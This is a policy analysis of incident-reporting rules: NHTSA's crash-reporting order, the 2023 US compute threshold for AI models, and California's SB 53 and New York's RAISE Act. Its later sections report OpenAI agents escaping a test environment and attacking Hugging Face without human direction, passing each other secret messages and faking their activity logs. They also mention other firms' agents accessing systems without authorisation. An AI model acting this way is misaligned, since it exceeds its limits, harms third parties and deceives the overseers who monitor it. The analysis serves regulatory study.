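NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) kept the one-day deadline for reporting crashes that involved deaths, hospital cases or vulnerable road users. It also widened the order, or at least made it harder to read narrowly, by counting a system as "engaged" even if the driver had tried to switch it on and failed. Without this definition, a company could have left out a crash in which the driver wrongly believed that the car was steering. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) described the amendment as a response to industry concerns that also formalised existing practice. NHTSA restarted the three-year term, moving the expiry date to 5 April 2026.

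After the 2024 election there was a chance that the order would disappear. Consumer Reports' *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) recalls a Reuters story that one of the president-elect's transition teams had recommended ending the programme. NHTSA kept it but reduced it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued on 24 April 2025 and in force from 16 June, made these changes:

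- The one-day deadline disappeared, and companies now have five calendar days for all serious crashes.
- A tow no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. It still does for automated driving.
- A crash has to include a strike on a vulnerable road user. Before, it was enough that such a person had contributed to the crash, for example by stepping into the road.
- Minor automated-driving crashes are reportable only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
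- One report per crash is enough, unless another company has materially different information.
- Companies no longer file a form in months when they have nothing to report.

The stated aim was to "maintain the safety benefits of reporting while reducing unnecessary burdens". The new expiry date is 24 April 2028.

NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026, when the three-year paperwork approval was running out. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice dated 26 May, it responded to fourteen comments and kept the order in its current form. It had started late, publishing its first notice on 4 March, two days before the approval turned three years old. NHTSA asked for an "extension" in March but a "reinstatement" in May, so the approval had apparently lapsed in between. The agency explained that nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval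 number. For some weeks, a company might therefore have had a defence for not reporting, although the order had almost two years left to run.

In the March notice, NHTSA also sought approval for changes that had been in force since the previous June. So it doesn't always wait for the budget office's approval before amending the order, and the long wait for the 2023 version was perhaps avoidable.

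### Two crashes under each version

Suppose another car rolls into a driverless taxi stopped at a red light. Nobody is hurt, no air bag deploys, both cars drive away, and the repair will cost $600. In a second crash, a car scrapes along a motorway barrier while its driver is using Level 2 assistance. The driver is unhurt and no air bag deploys, but the car needs a tow.

| Version | Effective date | Expiry date | Driverless taxi, $600 damage | Driver-assistance crash with a tow |
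|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 June 2021 | 29 June 2024 | Monthly report | One day, then an update on the tenth day |
| First amendment | 12 August 2021 | 29 June 2024 | Monthly report | One day, then an update on the tenth day |
| Second amendment | 15 May 2023 | 5 April 2026 | Monthly report | Five days |
| Third amendment | 16 June 2025 | 24 April 2028 | Not reportable | Not reportable |

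Both crashes would have to be reported if the facts were slightly different. If the taxi had rolled into the other car, the company would still have to report the crash, even for $600 of damage. If a driverless taxi had scraped along the barrier and needed a tow, its operator would have five days to report it.

The third amendment reflects a judgement about which reports NHTSA can use, not about how dangerous or informative either crash was. The agency says it wrote the $1,000 test to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. A crash that requires a tow is harder to dismiss as trivial, since a car that cannot drive away usually has more than superficial damage.

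### Counting reports before and after

NHTSA prepares estimates for the budget office of how many first reports to expect in a year, based on what companies have already filed. These estimates give the best sense of how reporting has grown.

| Type of report | Estimate of December 2021 | Estimate of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | 1,000 | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, serious crashes | 150 | 2,810 |
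| Automated driving, monthly reports | 200 | 2,615 |

The 2021 estimate is based on five months of reports under the original thresholds. NHTSA found that its 2026 figure for driver assistance matched the number of reports it was receiving under the narrower thresholds. By these figures, reports on driver assistance almost quadrupled and those on automated driving rose more than fifteenfold, while NHTSA was reducing what companies had to report.

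The reports do not show that automated vehicles have become more dangerous, because there are now far more of them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main US carmakers' association, estimates that more than a quarter of vehicles from the 2021 model year had Level 2 features. By the 2025 model year, about half of new vehicles offered one common type. NHTSA does not collect the number of miles driven with the systems in use, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The Alliance's *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* also warned against drawing broad conclusions from the raw number of incidents.

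The amendments also make it harder to compare reports over time. In December 2021 NHTSA estimated that 92 per cent of serious driver-assistance reports involved only a tow or an air bag. It did not separate the two, so the estimate does not show what share of reports was lost when the tow criterion was dropped. Before June 2025 several companies often reported the same crash, and NHTSA cautions that totals in some of its charts can therefore exceed the number of crashes. A drop in reports after that date could reflect fewer crashes, fewer duplicates or narrower rules.

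NHTSA publishes the reports under the third amendment in separate files and archives the earlier ones, which discourages people from combining the two series by accident. Researchers who want to compare them could start with air-bag crashes, which were reportable under all four versions of the order, and remove the duplicates. They would still need to account for the growing number of cars.

NHTSA's workload estimates are just as hard to compare. It estimated 31,319 hours a year in 2021 and 19,208 in 2026, and said its changes had substantially reduced the work. But in 2021 it had assumed, on the carmakers' advice, that a five-day report on driver assistance took 20 hours, while in 2026 it assumed two hours. At the old rate, the 3,704 driver-assistance reports alone would take about 74,000 hours. NHTSA has some grounds for a lower figure, including five years of practice and a shorter form,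 but most of the apparent saving comes from the new assumption.

### Complaints about duplicate and trivial reports

Carmakers and technology companies objected to duplicate reports from the start. If a supplier's software was driving a carmaker's vehicle for a taxi operator, all three companies might have to report the same crash. In 2021 several industry groups told NHTSA that it learned nothing from the extra copies. They proposed that the companies involved choose one to file, or that the company filing a report could tag the others.

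NHTSA refused, replying that one company may know something another doesn't, or hear of the crash earlier, and that it would struggle to enforce the order if a designated company left out what another knew. It also thought coordinating reports would save companies little work, because they would still have to do everything except fill in a one-page form.

The 2025 amendment largely gave the companies what they had asked for, but it kept a safeguard for NHTSA's main concern. A company with materially different information must still file its own report, and each company remains responsible for making sure somebody has reported. This looks like an improvement, because Wei and Heim found that duplicate reports in aviation often add details, and requiring separate reports only when the information is materially different should preserve many of those details without collecting identical forms.

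The decision to end the one-day deadline is less convincing. In 2021 companies had argued that reporting within one day was burdensome and likely to produce mistakes. NHTSA answered that a later deadline could stop it from inspecting the scene or the vehicle in time, and that experience had confirmed the value of prompt notice. In 2025 it extended the deadline for fatal crashes to five days without explaining why the evidence would still be available by then. In 2026 it still said the order was designed to obtain reports "while the evidence is still fresh".

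In 2026 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to go further and stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems. It argued that the driver remains in control and that other rules already provide information about defects. It also wanted to exclude all minor damage to automated vehicles, because even a slight bump can break sensors worth more than $1,000, and to shorten the window before a crash from 30 seconds to five.

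The Alliance's best argument is that the number of reports doesn't reflect all the work involved, because a carmaker has to check every crash it hears about before it knows whether to report it. Under the older early-warning rules, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. Not all involved cars with driver assistance, but the share that do is growing.

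NHTSA rejected all three requests. It replied that reports on driver assistance had contributed to numerous investigations and that the technology was still changing. The 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand over control, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is driving. Although the agency had changed the thresholds a year before, it added that changing the window now could make it difficult to compare trends with earlier versions of the order.

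### Crashes that dropped out

Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and campaigns for safety, had the opposite complaint. It welcomed the order's survival in 2025 but objected that the new version left out crashes companies previously had to report, and did little about companies that failed to report the rest. NHTSA publishes the reports, so crashes that companies no longer have to report will also be missing from the public record.

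NHTSA replied in 2026 that thousands of reports had shown it that "fender bender" incidents were less useful, and that dropping them freed staff to work on more severe ones. Companies must still report serious crashes involving a stationary automated vehicle. The agency also looks at consumer complaints, police reports and news stories, and manufacturers must still tell it about safety defects. Some commenters wanted near misses included, but NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies.

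This is a reasonable answer for the taxi at the red light. It is weaker for driver assistance, where the 2025 amendment removed the requirement to report crashes solely because they ended in a tow, and also removed some that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. If a car on Level 2 assistance swerves around a pedestrian and hits a parked vehicle, its maker now has to report the crash only if an air bag goes off or somebody goes to hospital. NHTSA can ask for more information about any crash it is investigating, but it first needs to know that the crash happened. A driver may complain, but has little reason to if they don't realise that the system was at fault.

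NHTSA could have moved these crashes to the monthly report instead of removing them. It could then still have seen the pattern without asking anyone to respond within days. But companies would still have had to check each crash, so this would not have addressed the Alliance's main objection.

### From an order to a regulation

NHTSA made the three amendments because it had a new website, because companies complained and it had learned from early reports, and because a new administration wanted lighter rules. None was prompted by a new ability of the vehicles. The definition of a crash has hardly changed since 2021. It refers to a physical impact that causes damage or injury, which looks the same after a software update. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment leaves no such simple sign, so a similar order for AI developers would probably need to change its definitions more often.

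The references to SAE's driving automation levels could go out of date sooner. All four versions of the order cite the April 2021 edition, so a new edition would not apply until NHTSA amended the order.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* reported this plan when the order was still due to expire in April 2026. As of May 2026, the agency had not published a proposal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants a regulation, because it argues that a reporting requirement covering most new cars should go through full public consultation.

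A regulation could cover every company that meets its definition, without a service list, and it would not have to expire. It would also be harder to weaken. The administration that took office in January 2025 issued a narrower order in about three months, and could have repealed the existing order about as quickly. To repeal a regulation, it would have had to publish a proposal, consider the comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court.

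The same procedure would slow improvements. NHTSA could limit the delay by putting only the settled parts into the regulation, such as the duty to report and the definition of a crash, and continuing to set deadlines and damage thresholds by order. It has changed the deadlines and thresholds twice in four years and will probably want to change them again if the number of automated vehicles keeps growing.

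## The computing threshold in the 2023 US executive order

NHTSA's crash-reporting order sorts vehicles by what their software does on the road. The Biden administration wanted reports on powerful AI models, including ones that nobody had built yet, so it chose a test that a company could apply in advance, based on the amount of computation used in training. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, also required the Commerce Secretary to keep the threshold up to date. The threshold had not changed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California later put the same threshold into its own law.

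### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

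Companies had to report any current or planned training of such models and how they protected that training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the models' weights (the trained parameters), how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until NIST issued guidance on these tests, companies had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

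The order required reports whether or not anything had gone wrong, so this was not incident reporting in the strict sense. But it came close to covering the problem that surfaced at OpenAI in July 2026, because the agents escaped during a test of the hacking skills on that list and the order applied before a model was released. Even so, a company could arguably have reported its test scores without mentioning that the agents had left the test environment.

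### The interim thresholds

The definition of a dual-use model depends largely on what the model can do, which a company may not know until it has trained one. The order therefore set numbers that would apply until the Secretary defined more detailed "technical conditions":

| Covered item | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
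| A computing cluster | A capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster of the listed size had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because the hardware never works at its maximum throughout.

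Section 4.2 does not explain why it uses computation, but one practical advantage is that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. The order called for reports on planned training, when there is no model yet to test. A common rule of thumb for estimating the computation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 x 10^25 operations, just under the threshold.

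A computing threshold also targets training, the expensive stage of development, which few companies can afford. Paul Scharre, commenting on the order for the think tank CNAS (2023), estimated that training a foundation model costs tens of millions of dollars and modifying one afterwards costs a few hundred dollars.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that US industry can supply the national defence. Like the vehicle safety law behind NHTSA's order, the Act allows the government to demand information without first writing a regulation. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was responsible for the scheme, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. This was 88 days after the order and two days before the deadline.

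BIS wanted regular reports, since a survey covers only one moment. It published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September and allowed a month for comments. Companies would have reported each quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the following six months. They would have had to keep filing for as long as they met the rule's conditions. A company that no longer met them could have stopped only after filing seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

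The notice also listed a category not in section 4.2, covering any other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS could have used this category to ask on the form about agents that broke their limits.

The rule would have slightly changed one of the interim thresholds. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump, clusters would have counted only if their network ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster. The threshold for models stayed at 10^26.

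The order told the Secretary to define the conditions and then "update as needed on a regular basis". This is weaker than a fixed review because it sets no interval, and "as needed" lets the Secretary judge whether an update is due. BIS wrote that it expected to make updates as the technology advanced, but it also named no date or triggering event. If the final rule had contained the computing threshold, changing that number would normally have required another proposal and round of comments.

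The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so Commerce could still send surveys but was no longer instructed to. NHTSA's crash order stayed in effect through the same change of administration, though with narrower thresholds. By then, NHTSA had published three and a half years of reports covering thousands of crashes, while the reports on AI models were confidential and had barely begun.

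### How a computing threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. They improve the design of models, the choice of training data and the training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If an ability first needs 10^26 operations, the amount it needs after t years is then

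10^26 / 6^t

This comes to about 1.7 x 10^25 after one year and 4.6 x 10^23 after three. The requirement falls tenfold roughly every 15 months, which is slightly longer than the order was in force. In the 317 days between the order and the proposed rule, it would have fallen to about a fifth of its original level.

The result depends heavily on the rate. The table compares sixfold progress with a slower and a faster rate, chosen for illustration.

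| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 | 3.7 x 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 x 10^25 | 2.8 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^23 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 x 10^25 | 1.0 x 10^24 | 1.0 x 10^23 |

To measure progress over several years, Ho and colleagues had to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Putting all the models on one scale lets researchers estimate how much less computation later models needed to reach the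 same capability.

The arithmetic assumes that the yearly rate is constant and the same for every ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The computation needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking could therefore fall faster or more slowly than the average.

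Estimates of progress also depend on the level of ability chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated that one earlier estimate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a difficult one. Progress in algorithms accounts for more of the gain when the target is difficult. Regulators are mostly interested in difficult targets, so an average rate may understate how quickly their threshold becomes outdated.

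Many improvements, however, help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a method saves only about a tenth of the computation in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A sixfold gain among the largest models would therefore not fully carry over to models a hundred times smaller, so the three-year figure of 4.6 x 10^23 is probably too low. Developers also keep many of their methods secret, so the arithmetic describes the most efficient company better than the others.

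### Models below the threshold in 2026

By late 2026, capable models were falling below the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer presented data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If the order had still been in force with its interim threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report on those models.

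*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on the post took Kaplan's wording to be consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If they did, the threshold would still have covered Anthropic because of those two models, but it would have missed others that were at or near the frontier when released. Kaplan's statement does not confirm the sixfold rate, because it gives no computation figures for models of equal ability in different years.

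### Lowering the number

The simplest fix is to lower the number, which keeps the main advantage of a computing threshold, that a developer knows before training whether it has to report. Anthropic (2026) suggested 10^25 in a policy framework that June. If progress is sixfold a year, this tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months, but the order was by then more than two and a half years old. A threshold equivalent to the original would have been just under 10^24.

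Whether the government should set the threshold that low depends on why it wants the reports. If it wants to monitor a particular dangerous ability, it has to lower the threshold as models need less computing to reach that ability, and more companies will have to report each year. If it wants to monitor only the most advanced models, the threshold should track the computing those models use, which may rise or fall. The order did not choose between these aims. Its definition of a dual-use model describes dangerous abilities, but only a few companies could expect to reach its threshold of 10^26 operations.

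An automatic yearly cut to the threshold would save the agency from revising the rule each time, but the rate is hard to choose. After three years, a schedule based on threefold yearly progress would give a threshold 37 times higher than one based on tenfold yearly progress. An agency could start with a cautious schedule and correct it when better measurements became available, but it would still need the power and the staff to do so.

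### Testing capabilities

A capability threshold would cover a model because of what it can do, however little computation went into it. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, had already objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In Kaplan's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of abilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This uses computation, but the operation count does not show which skills a model gained from it.

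A capability threshold cannot produce reports on planned training, because a company can run the tests only once it has a model. Tests also go out of date. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models within years or even months, because the best models all score near the top. An agency that switched from computation to tests would have to replace the tests, which is more work than changing a number.

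A capability threshold also gives developers a reason not to test very hard, because a high score brings a reporting duty. Independent evaluators would help, and both Kaplan and Anthropic's framework call for them. But a small company would then have to pay for an evaluation just to find out whether the law applied to it. Anthropic would introduce a capability threshold later, if the computation needed for dangerous models falls.

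### Company size and spending

Revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts and do not depend on how efficient its algorithms are. Anthropic's framework would cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. Universities and small start-ups would know immediately that they were exempt.

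A company's finances are a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, though. A test based on company size would miss a small company that built a hazardous model with an efficient method or cheaply modified one that somebody else had released. Large firms would also argue about which part of their revenue comes from AI.

Another weakness of the framework is that a developer would have to both meet the size test and train models with more than 10^25 operations. If training keeps getting more efficient, even a very large company's models could eventually fall below that number, leaving the company outside the law. The framework would require a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. If efficiency improves sixfold between reviews, the number could still be six times too high by the time of each review.

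The rule would work better if it covered developers that met either the size test or the computing test. Large developers would then stay covered whatever their models cost to train, and the computing threshold would mainly bring in smaller companies planning unusually large training runs. Capability tests could decide how much each company has to report, since a late result would do less damage there than in deciding who is covered. Some large companies with unremarkable models would be covered too, but a short report would be enough for them.

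### Finding out when to change the number

Governments would need to check any of these thresholds against new evidence from time to time. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that governments use developers' reports for several purposes, including recommending changes to computing thresholds. BIS's quarterly reports could have served this purpose well, since they would have let officials compare training plans and test results from several companies.

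But companies would have sent those reports only for models above the threshold, and the evidence that a threshold is too high comes from models below it. BIS could have learned that a model trained with 2 x 10^26 operations was good at hacking without learning that another company had reached the same level with a tenth of the computation. A yearly survey of companies whose models are somewhat below the threshold would provide much of the missing evidence, and BIS had shown in January 2024 that it could prepare and send a survey in less than three months.

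## Who may change the definitions in California and New York

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as the 2023 executive order, but it requires a state agency to reconsider that number every year. The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it doesn't require any agency to reconsider what counts as one. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody doubted that the law applied to a company like OpenAI, but state officials decided that the breach didn't meet the definition of a reportable incident.

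State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions are similar to those in SB 53, but it lets an agency write rules.

### What developers must report in California

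AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, count towards the total. Even an internal prototype that is not on the market can count. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million per violation.

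There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and outside any evaluation meant to provoke such deception

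A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

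Developers must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report later. The Office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from members of the public. The state's public records law does not apply to any of these reports.

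If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline is less useful than it looks because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to hurt somebody for the first time, the developer doesn't have to report the loss of control until somebody is hurt. Before then, the 24-hour deadline applies only if the model has deceived its developer.

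The duty also covers only incidents involving frontier models. The law encourages developers to report incidents with other models but does not require it. Anthropic could therefore choose whether to report an incident, however serious, with any of its 2026 models that fell below the computing threshold.

### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The July 2026 breach |
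|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
| Catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The right kind of conduct, but far too little damage |
| Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injuries |
| Deception of the developer | None | Arguable |

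Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents' conduct closely fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and had evaded their developer's control. But neither company reported any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the breach does not seem to have met the threshold for the kinds of incident that require harm.

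The deception category is harder to rule out. METR's independent study of the breach found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive technique that undermines monitoring. The law exempts evaluations meant to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Mission Local describes the exemption too broadly, summarising the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation.

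The remaining condition is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is weak evidence that agents might kill 50 people. But about 700 agents had just attacked another company with no human direction, and the law lists that kind of attack as a way a catastrophe could happen. SB 53 does not define how large an increase must be to count as material, or what to compare it with. Each developer has to judge this for its own models, despite having an obvious interest in the answer.

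Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings about the logs, but the Office's position does not seem to have changed since. In September its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, is less certain. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her summary of a bill to amend SB 53, she calls it "unclear" whether the breach or any other incident of the past year was reportable. Her view fits the law's text better than Snow's.

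Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover several other incidents either. Agents from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents took over a German website. California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI breach, which he can do without an incident report.

### How the definition became so narrow

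Legislators narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident in the last weeks before they passed the law. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes made to satisfy opponents of the bill. The changes limited some categories of incident to events that actually cause harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

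An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature, which made the law slower to update. The change made no difference in July 2026, because the attorney general could only have changed who had to report, and the law's limiting of incidents to actual harm mattered more.

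Another part of SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers, defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. Its definition applies to any general-purpose model, however much computation went into it, and includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads to property damage. This definition determines which employees have the special protection, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents, while the narrower one determines which incidents companies must report to the government. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft.

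### What the yearly review covers

When Mission Local asked about the gap, Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true of the rules on who must report. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review recent developments and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Department could also comment on the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", but it doesn't have to.

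The Department cannot change even those three definitions itself. It sends recommendations to the Legislature, which can adopt them, alter them or do nothing. The Legislature can also amend the definition of an incident without a recommendation.

Under SB 53, the Department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can check, and that let developers work out before training whether the law covers them. It must also follow a federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes. These instructions favour numerical measures such as computation and revenue. They make it difficult to recommend assessing risk by an agent's autonomy, setting and tools, as Matias and Zhang want.

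Large developers have a broader duty than the state to review their own rules. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and review all of it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

#### The Office's yearly report

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Legislators might use the report to judge whether the definition works, but it will leave out the best evidence that the threshold is too high if the Office still thinks that the Hugging Face breach fell below it.

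A report with few or no incidents would be hard to interpret, because developers might have had little to report or might be ignoring the law. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The Office could help by including how many submissions it judged not to qualify, and why. The Office would still depend on developers and the public to submit events that they aren't required to report.

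#### Federal rules as a substitute

The Office has one power that comes close to changing the definition. It may adopt a regulation that accepts a federal law, rule or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting requirements. The federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be at least substantially equivalent to California's. It does not have to require that any reports go to California.

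A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the Office. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with SB 53, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. Voluntary federal guidance can therefore become binding on a developer that opts in.

Suppose a federal agency published guidance asking developers to report every escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Office could accept it as stricter than state law. But developers that preferred to report less could keep to California's own definition, so the Office cannot use this power to make anyone report more. The power mainly saves developers from following two sets of rules. The Office must withdraw its acceptance if the federal text stops meeting the conditions, so it has to monitor the federal definition of an incident, although nobody has to monitor California's.

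### The bill to amend SB 53

The breach prompted an amendment before the first yearly review was due. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, legislators questioned AI executives and outside experts at another hearing (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill, AB 1, on 7 December, 139 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

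AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a story from the news service CalMatters. That change alone would not have made the July breach reportable, because nobody was hurt. The bill would also extend incident reporting to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents, according to Bauer-Kahan's summary.

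The bill would shorten the 15-day deadline to 24 hours. For imminent danger to life, it would shorten the deadline from 24 hours to one hour. If the internal compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July had been reportable and the deadline had run from that day, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 24-hour deadline would have required a report by 6 July, the day before OpenAI resumed its tests.

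A report alone would not have stopped the tests, but AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. Developers could meet the 24-hour deadline if California still required only a short description.

Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model internally, and evaluators chosen by the state would work inside large developers. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a test that would replace the current one based on revenue. Wiener supports amending his law and thinks the threshold that determines which companies must report should be lower.

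The Legislature can start work on the bill in January. A California law passed in 2027 normally takes effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the breach, unless two thirds of each chamber approve it as an urgent measure. Newsom planned an executive order to start the administrative work before the bills pass, but he is in his final weeks as governor, so his successor will decide on AB 1. Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions no change to the yearly review. If that review still excludes the definition of an incident, the next gap may again go unnoticed until an incident falls outside the definition.

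### New York's copy of the definition

According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final version aligned some key definitions with California's but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California.

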